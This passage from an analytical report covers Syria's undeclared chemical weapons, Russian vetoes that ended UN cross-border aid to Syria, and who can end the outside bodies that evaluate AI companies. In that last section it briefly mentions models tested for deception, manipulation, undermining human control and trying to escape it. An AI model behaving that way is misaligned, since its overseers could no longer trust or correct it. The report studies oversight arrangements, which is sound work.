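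Syria's UN ambassador said in June that the country had also handed over more than 60,000 pages, and by October the government counted about 100,000 documents (Jeles, 2026, in *Syria submits 100,000 documents on deposed regime’s chemical program*). The two figures may not measure the same thing, since one counts pages and the other documents.

### Why Syria got its vote back early

The OPCW's members had suspended Syria's rights in April 2021 and attached a strict condition. The Conference of the States Parties would restore them only after the Director-General reported that Syria had done three things:

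- declared the facilities behind the Ltamenah attacks;
- declared all the chemical weapons it still had;
- resolved every outstanding issue with its original declaration.

The OPCW wrote in its report of 24 May 2026 that Syria had not completed any of them. Syria got its rights back on 9 July.

This was possible because the Conference had changed the rule on 28 November 2025. The change gave the decision to the 41-member Executive Council and let the Council consider "any progress made", so it did not have to wait for Syria to finish. The Conference added that this would not set a precedent. In July the Council adopted by consensus a draft from Qatar, co-sponsored by 66 countries, according to Libnanews' *OPCW Executive Council Adopts Draft Decision by Qatar to Reinstate Syria's Rights* (2026).

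There was a good case for relaxing the condition, because members had imposed the suspension to press a government that no longer existed, and its successor was letting inspectors in. The new government may also be unable to meet the original terms in full. In October its foreign minister said that Assad's officials had hidden or destroyed records, and that mines and damage made some sites hard to examine (Xinhua's *وزير خارجية سوريا يعلن تدمير 42 قنبلة جوية كيميائية خلال أغسطس الماضي* (2026)).

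But a treaty binds a state whoever governs it, and members gave up a form of pressure while the hardest questions were still open. In September, speakers in the Security Council still counted 19 unresolved issues, the same number as before the finds. Members also substituted a political judgement about progress for a test that the Director-General could apply. The timing suggests wider diplomacy played a part, since the United States had announced a day earlier that it would remove Syria from its list of state sponsors of terrorism (Newsday, 2026).

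On balance the decision was reasonable, because the suspension had never given members much leverage. Its main drawback may come later, since the clause about precedent will not stop another suspended state from citing Syria to ask for the same treatment.

### Was Syria ever disarmed?

The finds refute the claim that Syria gave up everything in 2013 and 2014. Officials might have overlooked a few empty bombs in a depot, but they are much less likely to have forgotten a production facility.

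The discoveries since Assad fell do not show how much Syria kept. The munitions it declared in June were empty, and the public OPCW and UN accounts do not include the weight of the chemicals. The roughly 1,300 tons that Syria declared in 2013 may still have been most of what it had.

Even a small reserve could help explain the 2017 attacks, however. The OPCW had overseen the removal of Syria's declared sarin ingredients three years earlier, so anyone who blamed the government had to explain where it got more. The government's failure to declare a production facility and a nerve-agent ingredient is a simpler explanation than the ones Russia and Syria offered, which were that someone had copied the recipe or used stock the Americans had kept. Neither Nakamitsu nor the US representative named the ingredient in September, so it may not have been one that Syria used for the sarin at Khan Shaykhun.

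### Do the finds show who carried out the attacks?

The match between the recovered weapons and those used in the attacks is moderate evidence against the Syrian government. If its forces bombed Khan Shaykhun, one would expect to find bombs of that type in its stores. But a group that wanted to frame the government would have tried to imitate a Syrian weapon, so one would expect a match in that case too. The finds do rule out the possibility that the government had no such weapons.

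Abdulghany went further and called hexamine, which the inspectors also found, a "technical signature" linking Assad's forces to the attacks on Ghouta and Ltamenah. That claim is too strong if it refers to hexamine alone, because the chemical has ordinary industrial uses. Hexamine is stronger evidence when found with sarin ingredients and mixing equipment.

Several kinds of evidence could connect a weapon to a particular attack.

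An order naming a unit, a target and a date would be the best evidence, particularly if depot records showed that the same unit had collected chemical bombs. The Mechanism never established who gave the orders. The papers Syria has handed over may contain such records, but they will take a long time to read, and officials may not have written down the most incriminating orders.

The OPCW has published the result of one check of flight logs, which covered the Hama airbase's records for the Kafr Zeita attack and was inconclusive. Flight logs are most useful as evidence when they do record a flight.

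A laboratory could compare impurities in the newly found chemicals with those in the samples from Khan Shaykhun, as one did in 2017 with Syria's declared stock. A match would show that the sarin could have come from the hidden supply, but not who released it.

Investigators can now compare photographs of the filler cap and casing from Khan Shaykhun with a complete M4000 bomb, without relying on an unnamed source. They could also weigh and measure one to help settle whether such a bomb could have made the crater and how far it would have travelled after release. For the 42 bombs already destroyed, they would have to rely on what inspectors recorded beforehand.

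The OPCW's May report and Nakamitsu's September briefing both describe the discovery and disposal of weapons, so it is not surprising that neither includes an order, a flight log or a laboratory match tying the newly found weapons to an attack.

Trials may reveal more. By June 2026 Syria had arrested 18 people suspected of involvement in the chemical weapons programme, including senior military officers. The UK government (2026) said that alleged perpetrators of the Ghouta attack were among those recently arrested. In September the Syrian ambassador, Ibrahim Olabi, told the Security Council that Syria was preparing its first court hearing on the use of chemical weapons. Insiders could supply the names that the Mechanism lacked, but they would be testifying in the custody of their former enemies, so a court would need documents or physical evidence to support their testimony.

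### What Russia says now

Russia has not accepted that the weapons belonged to Assad's government. In June its representative accused the OPCW of rushing to "assign blame" and told its supporters to "cool their ardour", according to the United Nations' *‘Momentous Discovery’ Marks ‘Major Leap Forward’ in Accountability for Syria’s Chemical Weapons*. In September he welcomed the return of Syria's rights, but said the OPCW had dragged out the dispute over the declaration for more than ten years to put pressure on Damascus. He also noted that armed groups had held much of Syria during the war and that Islamic State had used chemical weapons.

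The complaint that the OPCW was dragging out the Syrian chemical-weapons file now looks unfounded. The OPCW kept the file open because it suspected that Syria was hiding weapons, and discoveries since Assad fell have confirmed that suspicion.

His request for evidence of ownership is fairer, because the new government has an interest in incriminating Assad. President Ahmad al-Sharaa led the offensive that overthrew Assad and had earlier founded the Nusrah Front, the group that controlled Khan Shaykhun when the Mechanism investigated. Olabi has stressed that Syrian experts played the leading part in the May discovery, so it matters who reached the sites first and whether inspectors saw the weapons in place. The OPCW could answer much of this by publishing serial numbers, photographs and some of the papers found at the sites.

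The theory that armed groups owned the weapons is still unlikely. Aerial bombs are of little use to a group without an air force. A group could have captured some, but that would not explain the undeclared production facility. Russia offered no evidence at the September meeting that any group had owned these weapons.

Russia also objects to an October 2025 OPCW decision that allows faster on-site destruction in exceptional cases, and to the "Breath of Freedom" task force, in which Syria works with seven other countries to find and remove the remaining chemical weapons. Russia's representative said the task force operated outside the OPCW and had no authority to identify or destroy weapons. China's representative was milder in June, saying the Council should close the issue quickly so that Syria could spend its resources on reconstruction.

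### What the vetoes did not prevent

The 2017 vetoes should not be blamed for the hidden weapons, because they ended only the Mechanism, which investigated attacks that had already happened. Inspectors could still check Syria's declaration, and Resolution 2118 still gave them the right to visit any site, declared or not. They had that right for more than eleven years under Assad and did not find these weapons.

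The inspectors' right to go anywhere was of limited use because the Syrian government did not tell them the truth. They didn't know where to look, and they depended on the government for visas, safe passage and honest answers. They worked out from inconsistencies in Syria's answers that its declaration was incomplete, and they kept reporting this, but they could not find what Syria was hiding.

The veto may have contributed indirectly. The Security Council had promised to impose measures if Syria broke its obligations, but after Russia vetoed sanctions in February 2017, Assad could see that he had little to fear from the Council. UN sanctions would have bound Russia too, so they might have hurt more than the Western sanctions already in place.

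It is doubtful that they would have worked. Nanar Hawach, an analyst at the International Crisis Group, told Arab News that ten years of threats, sanctions and military strikes had failed to uncover the weapons. He credited the change of government, and said the new leaders were cooperating because it helped them win sanctions relief and diplomatic acceptance. If he is right, they could become less cooperative once they have both, which is a reason to inspect the remaining sites quickly.

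The end of the Mechanism still affects what investigators can do with the finds. The OPCW's Investigation and Identification Team can compare the recovered bombs with the fragments from Ltamenah because it investigated that case. It has no mandate to reopen the Khan Shaykhun case, where a similar comparison could test the Mechanism's most disputed finding. That leaves the Khan Shaykhun comparison to prosecutors, the UN Commission of Inquiry, or the General Assembly's evidence-gathering body, the IIIM.

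## How did vetoes end the Council's authorization of cross-border aid?

From July 2014, the Security Council let UN convoys enter Syria from neighbouring countries without the Syrian government's consent. The authorization always had an end date, and Russia used the renewal deadlines to cut the number of authorized border crossings from four to one before vetoing the last renewal in July 2023. Aid continued because the Syrian government then permitted it on its own terms.

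### Resolution 2165

In resolution 2139 of February 2014, the Council demanded that the warring parties let aid through. The Syrian government still refused to consent to cross-border deliveries, according to the American Society of International Law (ASIL 2014).

On 14 July all fifteen members voted for *Resolution 2165 (2014)*. It authorized UN agencies and their partners to deliver aid through the crossings at Bab al-Salam and Bab al-Hawa on the Turkish border, Al-Yarubiyah on the Iraqi border and Al-Ramtha on the Jordanian border. The UN had to notify the Syrian government but did not need its permission. The Jordan Times' *UN Security Council authorises cross-border aid access in Syria* (2014) reported that Syria had warned it would regard such deliveries as an attack.

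The resolution also created a UN monitoring team. Its staff watched agencies load the lorries in the neighbouring countries and observed any customs inspection that followed, to confirm that the cargo was humanitarian. They had no mandate to track the goods inside Syria.

The resolution limited only the authorization and the monitoring to 180 days. Its requirement that all Syrian parties allow "immediate and unhindered" delivery of aid had no end date.

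### Ten renewals

The table gives votes as for, against and abstaining. Most of the counts come from Security Council Report's *In Hindsight* (2020) and UN Press' *Security Council Renews Cross-Border Aid Operations into Syria's North-West for Six Months* (2022).

| Adopted | Resolution | Crossings | Length | Vote |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| July 2014 | 2165 | All four | 180 days | 15–0–0 |
| December 2014, 2015 and 2016 | 2191, 2258 and 2332 | All four | One year each | 15–0–0 each time |
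| December 2017 | 2393 | All four | One year | 12–0–3 (Russia, China and Bolivia abstained) |
| December 2018 | 2449 | All four | One year | Adopted; Russia and China abstained |
| 10 January 2020 | 2504 | Bab al-Salam and Bab al-Hawa | Six months | 11–0–4 (Russia, China, the UK and the US abstained) |
| 11 July 2020 | 2533 | Bab al-Hawa | One year | 12–0–3 (Russia, China and the Dominican Republic abstained) |
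| 9 July 2021 | 2585 | Bab al-Hawa | Six months, then six more | Adopted at the first attempt |
| 12 July 2022 | 2642 | Bab al-Hawa | Six months | 12–0–3 (France, the UK and the US abstained) |
| 9 January 2023 | 2672 | Bab al-Hawa | Six months | Adopted at the first attempt |

Russia and China cast the first vetoes on 20 December 2019, against a draft that would have kept three crossings for a year. Belgium, Germany and Kuwait, which drafted the Council's texts on aid to Syria, had dropped Al-Ramtha from it because nobody had used that crossing for 18 months. A Russian draft with two crossings for six months then got only five votes. In the record of the UN Security Council's *8697th meeting* (2019), the British ambassador, Karen Pierce, said her country would not negotiate "with a gun held to our heads".

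Three weeks later, a few hours before the deadline, the Council authorized aid through two crossings for six months. The drafters had removed Al-Yarubiyah from their text that day so that it would pass, according to Security Council Report (2020). Britain and the United States abstained because they thought the result inadequate. Kelly Craft, the US ambassador, said that her country could not veto the only text that would allow any aid.

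In July 2020 the Council voted on five drafts in less than a week. Russia and China vetoed a draft that would have kept two crossings open for a year, then another that would have kept two open for six months. Two Russian drafts, which would have kept only Bab al-Hawa open, failed with four votes in favor of each. Seven members voted against the second Russian draft, which would have kept the crossing open for a year. The next day, six of those seven voted for a Belgian and German draft that also kept Bab al-Hawa open for a year but left out Russia's request for a report on the harm done by Western sanctions.

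The 2021 renewal went more smoothly, and a Council member told Security Council Report that "every country got something it wanted in the end" (*August 2021 Monthly Forecast*). The renewal ran for six months, and then for six more once the Secretary-General had issued a report. The second period began in January 2022 without a new vote.

In July 2022, Ireland and Norway proposed renewing the authorization for a year, with an option for the Council to end it after six months. Russia wanted a six-month renewal, with a new resolution required for any extension. Aid would continue under the Irish and Norwegian proposal unless the Council acted to stop it, whereas under Russia's it would stop unless the Council acted to renew it. The same difference decided the fate of the Joint Investigative Mechanism, which ended when the Council failed to renew it. Russia vetoed the Irish and Norwegian draft,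 its own draft got two votes, and the authorization lapsed for two days before the Council adopted the six-month renewal Russia had asked for.

### What Russia gained at each deadline

| Deadline | Drafts that Russia vetoed | Russia's own drafts | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| January 2020 | Three crossings, one year | Two crossings, six months | Two crossings, six months |
| July 2020 | Two crossings, one year; then two crossings, six months | One crossing, six months; then one crossing, one year | One crossing, one year |
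| July 2022 | One crossing, one year unless stopped halfway | One crossing, six months | One crossing, six months |
| July 2023 | One crossing, nine months | One crossing, six months | No authorization |

Each time these disputes ended in a renewal, the Council adopted the crossings and duration from a Russian draft it had already rejected. Russia made one concession on duration, moving from six months to a year in July 2020. It also failed to get some of its wording into the texts. On 11 July 2020, a Russian amendment on delivering aid from inside Syria and a Chinese one that alluded to sanctions each got eight votes, one too few to pass.

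Russia had this advantage because the members who wanted the aid had more to lose than it did if the authorization expired. The US representative said in July 2022 that his country had let the six-month text pass because aid workers considered a short extension "better than nothing".

Russia may not have wanted deliveries to stop. Its declared aim was the "gradual closure of the crossing points", and Security Council Report thought that keeping Bab al-Hawa open had suited both Russia and Syria. Al-Monitor (2024) pointed out that a food crisis in the north-west could have sent many more refugees into Turkey, whose wishes mattered to Damascus. To get its way in the Council, Russia only had to be more willing than the other members to risk a lapse in the authorization.

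### The case against the crossings

Nebenzia called the arrangement an emergency measure that had outlived its purpose. By December 2019 the Syrian government had retaken most of the country, and he said aid for those areas no longer needed to come from abroad. He called deliveries through Al-Yarubiyah "insignificant". China's ambassador, Zhang Jun, said Syria's sovereignty required the UN to coordinate with the Syrian government and prioritize aid from within the country. Both wanted more "cross-line" aid, which lorries carry from government territory across the front lines.

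This argument was good for areas the government controlled but weak for the rest. The government did not control Al-Yarubiyah, as Germany's ambassador noted, and the French representative said that Damascus granted permits sparingly and used aid for political ends. Cross-line convoys also remained too small. Brazil, which was sympathetic to some of Russia's concerns, said in July 2022 they could not yet match the scale of cross-border aid.

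Russia's complaint about slow progress had some substance. Dmitry Polyanskiy, its deputy ambassador, said that work on the promises in the 2021 resolution had begun only in May 2022, shortly before the next vote. But any convoy from Damascus needed the cooperation of both the Syrian government, which was Russia's ally, and the armed groups on the other side.

The second objection was that armed groups took the aid. Nebenzia said that militants kept UN staff out and controlled distribution, and Syria said the Nusrah Front lived off the deliveries. Supporters replied that the UN checked the cargo, and the US ambassador in 2022, Linda Thomas-Greenfield, called Bab al-Hawa one of the most closely monitored crossings in the world. This did not fully answer the objection, because the monitors confirmed what went into the lorries but not who received it. But closing the crossings was a poor remedy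 because it would also end the monitoring.

Russia and China also blamed Western sanctions for much of the hardship in Syria. The United States and European members answered that food and medicine were exempt. Sanctions can still harm the wider economy despite such exemptions, but lifting them would not have given aid convoys a route into Idlib.

### What the cuts cost

The loss of Al-Yarubiyah affected medical aid most. The UN's *Security Council beats midnight deadline, approves Syria cross-border aid in contentious vote* (2020) reports that medical aid through the crossing reached 1.4 million people and made up 40 per cent of the medicines delivered to the north-east. Eight to ten lorries of medical supplies were waiting to cross when the Council closed it. Nebenzia was right that traffic was light, as only 40 UN convoys had used the crossing in the previous year (International Rescue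 Committee, 2020), but the number of lorries is a poor measure of the value of the medicine they carried.

After Bab al-Salam closed in July 2020, aid for northern Aleppo had to travel further and cross lines of control inside Syria. The Secretary-General reported that the available roads were few, congested and not always open (United Nations, 2020). Bab al-Hawa was already operating at high capacity.

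The charity World Vision said that six-month renewals did not give agencies enough time to plan (Isaza, 2022). Britain's ambassador warned that agencies would keep stockpiling for a closure that might not come. The six-month term agreed in July 2022 also ended in January, when people needed the most help.

Speakers in the Council often said that four million people depended on the crossings. That is close to the number of people in need in the north-west, 4.1 million by 2022. The lorries reached about 2.7 million people a month in 2023, according to UN News' *Security Council fails to reach consensus on Syria aid lifeline*.

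### The last veto

In February 2023 an earthquake killed more than 50,000 people in Turkey and Syria. Assad then let the UN use two more crossings from Turkey, Bab al-Salam and Al-Ra'ee, and later extended the permission until 13 August. Some aid could therefore reach the north-west whatever the Council decided, which made a lapse in the authorization less risky for Russia. Nebenzia cited the two crossings when he defended his veto.

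Security Council Report's *In Hindsight* (2023) describes the final negotiations. Brazil and Switzerland, by then the drafters, first proposed renewing the authorization for a year, while Russia proposed six months. On 10 July, the day the authorization expired, the elected members agreed on nine months. The United Arab Emirates passed on a proposal from Russia and Syria for six months, followed by three more if Syria agreed in writing. Both sides were now discussing nine months but disagreed over whether Syria could refuse the last three. The drafters left this proposal out of their text because they thought most members would reject it.

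On 11 July Russia vetoed the nine-month draft. Its own six-month draft failed, with only Russia and China in favor, France, Britain and the United States against, and the ten elected members abstaining. Nebenzia had told the Council that it could "go ahead and close down" the arrangement if the Russian draft failed, and that Russia would not accept a technical rollover of any length (The New Arab).

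Russia's veto ended the authorization, but the three Western members also rejected a Russian draft that would have extended it until January. They had let six-month renewals pass before. France objected, correctly, that this one would again expire in winter, but the result was six months of access on terms set by Damascus. Accepting the Russian draft would probably have been better for the aid operation, even if Russia had ended the authorization at the next deadline.

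### Aid with Syria's permission

The UN lost the use of Bab al-Hawa, which had handled about 85 per cent of cross-border deliveries, for at least four weeks, but it still had Syria's permission to use the other two crossings. PBS published an Associated Press story that day with a headline saying the UN was ending its aid to the north-west from Turkey, which was wrong about the aid as a whole.

On 13 July Syria offered the UN six months' use of Bab al-Hawa. Its letter said the UN must not communicate with "terrorist" entities, and that the Red Cross and the Syrian Arab Red Crescent should supervise distribution. OCHA, the UN's humanitarian office, objected to both conditions because its staff had to talk to whoever controlled the area, and neither organization was present in the north-west.

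Syria and the UN reached an understanding in August. Syria allowed the UN to use Bab al-Hawa for six months and the other two crossings for three, and agreed to deliveries across the front lines at Sarmada and Saraqib, according to Daily Sabah. Syria extended the permissions in early 2024.

This was nominally better access than the Council's resolution 2672 had given, with three crossings from Turkey instead of one. But the Syrian government could now withdraw its permission for aid to people living under its opponents without a Council vote. Russia had complained for years that nobody could tell where the aid went, yet its veto let the mandate of the UN monitors at Bab al-Hawa expire, which removed one of the few checks.

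Traffic fell sharply afterwards. About 5,000 lorries crossed in 2023, 4,000 of them at Bab al-Hawa, according to Daily Sabah. OCHA counted 807 in 2024. The two figures may not measure the same thing, and Syria's control may not have caused the fall, since funding also determines how many lorries agencies can send.

### Did the UN need anyone's permission?

Nebenzia argued in 2019 that humanitarian law requires the consent of the receiving state. He cited Article 70 of the first Additional Protocol to the Geneva Conventions and General Assembly resolution 46/182, which sets out principles for UN relief. The protocol covers wars between states, so it is weak support for an argument about a civil war. The resolution is stronger support. Even Belgium's ambassador, who was defending the crossings, called them an exception to the resolution's principles.

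Some supporters of the crossings denied that consent was necessary. Syrian Forum USA, an advocacy group, argued in its 2023 *Public Statement* that outside organizations could run relief operations in Syria remotely without violating its sovereignty, and that if anyone had to consent, the groups controlling the north-west could do so. It also argued that a government may not arbitrarily refuse impartial aid. The UN Secretary-General had likewise said in 2014 that arbitrarily withholding consent for the crossings violated humanitarian law.

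The rule against arbitrary refusal is the best part of this argument, but a government's unlawful refusal does not automatically allow others to enter without its consent. The rule also became harder to apply once Syria had consented with conditions. Accepting consent from whoever held the ground would have avoided the problem, but in Idlib that meant accepting it from Hay'at Tahrir al-Sham, the successor to the Nusrah Front.

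No court settled the question, and the UN acted cautiously. It stopped using the Bab al-Hawa crossing when the authorization expired, and OCHA told the Council that Syria's permission "can be a basis" for lawful operations. If the advocates were right, the UN had less reason to stop, and Russia's veto could block the aid partly because the UN treated the authorization as necessary.

### After Assad

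The dispute lost its practical importance when Assad fell in December 2024. That month the UN said that deliveries from Turkey were unimpeded, and on one day 21 lorries carried enough food into Idlib for 175,000 people (UN News, *Aid trucks deliver food to northwest Syria*). Traffic in 2025 was more than four times what it was in 2024.

The UN ended the operation on 31 December 2025 because supplies could increasingly enter Syria through ordinary trade. Its lorries had made more than 65,000 journeys since 2014, according to UN News' *UN winds down Türkiye-Syria aid route, after more than 65,000 lifesaving journeys* (2026).

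### The General Assembly's debates

In April 2022 the General Assembly adopted resolution 76/262, in which it decided to meet within ten working days of any veto to debate the situation that the veto concerned. The July 2022 veto on aid to Syria was the second to trigger this rule.

By the time the Assembly met on 21 July, the Council had already adopted its six-month compromise, and Brazil's ambassador wondered whether the debate was still necessary, according to UN Press' *Speakers Debate Terms, Merits of Cross-Border Aid Operations in Syria's North-West*. The debate did make Russia explain its veto to the full UN membership. Polyanskiy said the only disagreement was whether the second six months needed a new resolution, and that Russia would not object to another extension if others kept their promises on cross-line aid, rebuilding basic services and transparency. Russia did let the January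 2023 renewal through, but the July compromise had already anticipated that renewal, so the debate had little to do with it.

The Assembly met again on 19 July 2023, six days after Syria's offer, but the debate did not restore the authorization. Many states condemned the veto, while others defended Syria's sovereignty (United Nations, *General Assembly*). Syria's ambassador complained that some were using the session to attack Russia.

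Before the 2022 debate, Amnesty International's secretary general, Agnès Callamard, had called on the General Assembly to take over responsibility for protecting people who needed aid (*Syria/UN*). The Assembly's resolutions do not generally bind states, so it could not have forced Syria to accept convoys. But if UN agencies needed no authorization, the Assembly's political backing might have been enough for them to keep using Bab al-Hawa.

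The debates have not made vetoes rarer. In March 2025 the Assembly's president, Philémon Yang, said that vetoes had continued to become more frequent since 2022, and urged members to consider how to make the debates more binding (Global Issues, *UN Assembly President calls for just and lasting peace in Ukraine*).

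## Who can end the bodies that check AI?

Most outside groups that examine advanced AI systems work inside the companies that build them, and those companies can end the arrangement. Governments run a few other bodies, and the UN has a scientific panel on AI that no state can veto. International inspectors for AI have been proposed, but none exist.

METR, a nonprofit that tests advanced AI models, has staff inside Anthropic, which makes the Claude models. In November 2026, OpenAI, which makes ChatGPT, agreed to host METR, Apollo Research, Transluce and Goodfire. Proposals for bodies to check AI are usually modeled on the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) in Vienna, which inspects nuclear sites. The Machine Intelligence Research Institute, an American nonprofit, has drafted a treaty that works differently.

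| Body | Created by | Paid by | Who controls access | If nobody acts | Who could end it |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| METR at Anthropic | Agreement between the two | METR takes no payment; Anthropic supplies free use of its models | Anthropic | Each new assessment needs Anthropic's cooperation | Anthropic or METR |
| Transluce and Apollo Research at OpenAI | Agreements with OpenAI | Transluce takes no payment; OpenAI covers its computing | OpenAI | Pilots end after six weeks (Transluce) and four months (Apollo) | OpenAI or the assessor |
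| UK AI Security Institute | UK government, 2023 | UK government | Mostly the companies | Continues while it has a budget | UK government |
| EU AI Office | European Commission, 2024 | EU budget | The Commission, by law | Continues | The Commission can reorganise it; removing its legal powers takes new legislation |
| UN scientific panel on AI | General Assembly, 2025 | UN supplies the secretariat | Nobody has to grant it any | Members' terms end in February 2029 | A majority in the Assembly |
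| IAEA | Treaty, 1957 | Member states | Inspection agreements with each state | Continues | No single state, though each can leave |
| Draft superintelligence treaty | Proposal, 2025 | Budget that the US and China must both approve | The US and China must both approve challenge inspections | Limits on AI stay; new decisions fail | Either country could paralyse it |

These bodies also do different jobs. Assessment means judging how capable or dangerous an AI system is, or how well a company's safeguards work. Verification could mean checking whether a data centre has trained a larger model than a treaty allows, and attribution would mean naming the company or state responsible. Ordering a halt is a separate power, which METR and OpenAI's assessors do not have.

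### METR at Anthropic

In September 2026 Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, promised outside evaluators "ongoing, employee-like access" and compared them to the supervisors whom regulators place inside banks. Gyges (2026), in *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?*, rejected the comparison, arguing that the evaluator METR was too small and too close to Anthropic, and that Anthropic could revoke any authority METR had. METR had acknowledged that some of its staff have strong social ties to people at AI companies, and that the research centre where it works also hosts some of those people.

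Gyges is right about who can end the arrangement. A bank cannot dismiss its supervisor, because the supervisor's powers come from law. According to Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026), the company has signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, in which companies pledged to work with external auditors or evaluators. Ending all outside evaluation would break that pledge, but replacing METR with a more agreeable evaluator apparently would not.

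But METR has already published something that Anthropic might have preferred to keep quiet. Its staff worked at the company from 12 August to 29 October, held about fifteen interviews and studied internal data on computing, staffing and the use of AI. They estimated that Anthropic was improving its models about twice as fast as it had between March 2024 and October 2025, according to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026). They guessed that AI accounted for about 80 per cent of the speed-up. METR's report led some people in the field to call for regulating companies that use AI to build more powerful AI, according to NPR's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026).

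Boero's *Six évaluateurs indépendants s'installent chez Anthropic* (2026) reported that Anthropic has no veto over what METR publishes. Anthropic can remove non-public information, though, and METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) discloses that the company redacted most of the evidence METR had found most informative. Anthropic said it wanted to remove confidential information that could help other developers move faster.

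That is a plausible reason, and METR was free to state its main conclusions and how much they depended on hidden evidence. But outsiders have to take much of the reasoning on trust, as readers of the Joint Investigative Mechanism's reports did with flight times from unnamed sources. Redaction was a smaller problem in METR's earlier pilot with Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI. METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* states that, except where noted, none of the companies had redacted anything important to its conclusions. That pilot examined the risk of AI agents misbehaving inside the companies, while the autumn report dealt with the speed of research, which competitors would like to know about.

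Funding is another weakness of these arrangements, though less so for METR, which took no payment from Anthropic. Anthropic pays the consulting firm Accenture to place evaluators inside Anthropic. Stanciuc (2026), in *Anthropic is funding its own independent evaluator*, noted that Anthropic's announcement also said pooled or government funding would be better. Anthropic's criteria for independence include holding no equity in the company under evaluation, but an evaluator could meet that test and still worry about losing a client.

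### OpenAI's pilots

Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, promised "employee-like access" in September, but the terms announced in November were narrower. Transluce's *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI* says that its access is not comparable to an employee's.

In a six-week pilot starting in early December, Transluce's staff will review how OpenAI tests its models for deception, manipulation and similar behaviour. OpenAI must approve each person Transluce sends, and can screen them for security problems and conflicts of interest. Transluce may ask for more access during the pilot, but OpenAI decides whether to grant it. They plan a fuller assessment in early 2027 but have not settled the details.

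OpenAI can request redactions of intellectual property and other non-public information. Transluce also cannot publish results about models that OpenAI uses only internally, though it will have access to at least one. If it found something alarming in such a model, it could tell the Safety and Security Committee of the OpenAI Foundation's board, which will receive the full report, but not the public. The restriction on internal models is the most serious in the agreement, because a company's internal models may be more capable than those it has released.

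Apollo Research's *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026) describes a longer project in which six people will spend four months studying whether models try to undermine human control. Apollo's staff may talk freely only to employees OpenAI approved in advance. If anyone else approaches them, they must involve OpenAI before any substantive conversation. Terms quoted in Mowshowitz's *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators* (2026) also bar them from publishing what employees tell them unless OpenAI formally confirms it or they can establish it independently.

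Sydney Von Arx, who founded the AI safety group Nightingale, told NPR that none of the assessors could read OpenAI's internal Slack messages. She said conversations with employees help evaluators learn what they have missed. OpenAI answered that no standards yet exist for this kind of assessment and that it expects to deepen its relationships with the assessors over time.

In the other two projects, METR will look for misbehaviour in OpenAI's largest reinforcement learning run, a stage of training in which a model learns from rewards, while Goodfire will study how models work internally, mainly to help OpenAI's own researchers improve safety. Mowshowitz thought Goodfire's work looked a lot like contract work. It may well be useful, but it is hard to count it as outside oversight.

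The assessors did win the right to describe what OpenAI refused them. Transluce will report which requests OpenAI declined and how that affected its conclusions. Apollo can disclose that OpenAI would not confirm something an employee said. These rights can expose obstruction only if the assessors use them and people outside the company care.

They would not keep an assessor inside the company. The pilots will end unless OpenAI agrees to more, so it does not have to cancel them. The Joint Investigative Mechanism also depended on renewal, but its investigators were in a stronger position. Syria had no vote on the renewal and needed Russia to veto it, while OpenAI is the party under examination and can refuse a renewal itself.

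### Is there anything to verify yet?

Cotra (2026), in *Evidence about risk should be transparent*, argued that it is premature to speak of evaluators "verifying" safety, as companies and their critics often do, because AI companies rarely make standard claims about risk that an outsider could clearly confirm or refute. There is no agreed method for measuring whether a powerful model might try to escape human control.

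METR's estimate for Anthropic illustrates her point. METR thought the pace had most likely doubled, but would not have been surprised by a figure near 1.3 or 3 times the old rate. If a treaty had capped the pace at 1.5 times the old rate, METR could not have said with confidence whether Anthropic had broken it. METR's best estimate would have pointed to a breach, but Anthropic could reasonably have disputed it.

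Some claims are much easier to check, such as how many AI chips a company owns or whether a particular data centre is switched off. A body that checked those would be doing work closer to the OPCW's count of Syria's declared weapons. Like the OPCW, it would also have to worry about anything undeclared.

### National institutes and the EU

The British government founded what is now the AI Security Institute in 2023, inside its technology ministry and without an act of Parliament. The institute tests models before and after release, largely by agreement with the companies that develop them. A British minister could close or redirect it, and companies could stop sharing unreleased models, but a rival government cannot veto its budget.

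The Biden administration set up the American equivalent, the AI Safety Institute, in 2023. In 2025 the Trump administration renamed it the Center for AI Standards and Innovation and put more weight on competitiveness. The body survived, and changing its priorities didn't require any foreign country to object.

The European Union's AI Office has a firmer legal basis. The European Commission created it in 2024 as part of its own staff. Under the EU's AI Act, the Commission can demand documents from companies that provide general-purpose models, evaluate the models, and fine a company up to 3 per cent of its worldwide turnover or 15 million euros, whichever is higher. It can also require a company to restrict a model or withdraw it from the market. The Act set August 2026 as the start of enforcement for these models.

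The Commission could reorganise the office, but the office would keep its powers under the Act. To repeal them, the Commission would have to propose a new law, and the European Parliament and a qualified majority of governments would have to agree. The powers continue unless they are repealed, so no single member state can end them with a veto.

This is the strongest of the existing arrangements, and the only one here that comes close to a power to order a halt. But an order to withdraw a model from the European market would not stop an American company from continuing to train it in the United States, or a Chinese company from using it at home.

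### The UN panel

The General Assembly established the Independent International Scientific Panel on Artificial Intelligence on 26 August 2025, in resolution 79/325. Its 40 members come from universities, companies, governments and other organisations, according to Minkara. They produce an annual report on AI's opportunities, risks and effects.

The United States opposed the UN's artificial intelligence panel and asked for a recorded vote on its members. It called the panel a "significant overreach" of the UN's mandate and told the UN to concentrate on its core work, such as peace and security. The General Assembly appointed the members by 117 votes to 2, with only Paraguay joining the United States and with Tunisia and Ukraine abstaining (United Nations, *General Assembly Appoints Artificial Intelligence Panel*). In the Security Council, the United States could have vetoed a similar proposal.

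The members' terms run from 12 February 2026 to 11 February 2029. The panel could lapse if the Assembly then neglects to appoint new members. But to stop the appointments, a state would have to persuade a large part of the UN's membership, and in 2026 the United States persuaded almost no other members.

The panel has much less power to threaten anyone than the Mechanism had. It summarises existing research. It does not inspect companies, verify a treaty or name offenders, and a developer can ignore it without legal consequences. If companies withhold their most important results, the panel will have to work without them.

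The panel may face a milder version of the dispute over the Mechanism's impartiality. Ukraine abstained because of Russia's nominee, who the Ukrainian representative said helped manage a leading state-owned bank. Britain's representative asked the panel's members to publish rules for using evidence and handling disagreements. Publishing them would be sensible, since the panel has influence only if people believe its reports.

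### How the atomic agency finds a breach

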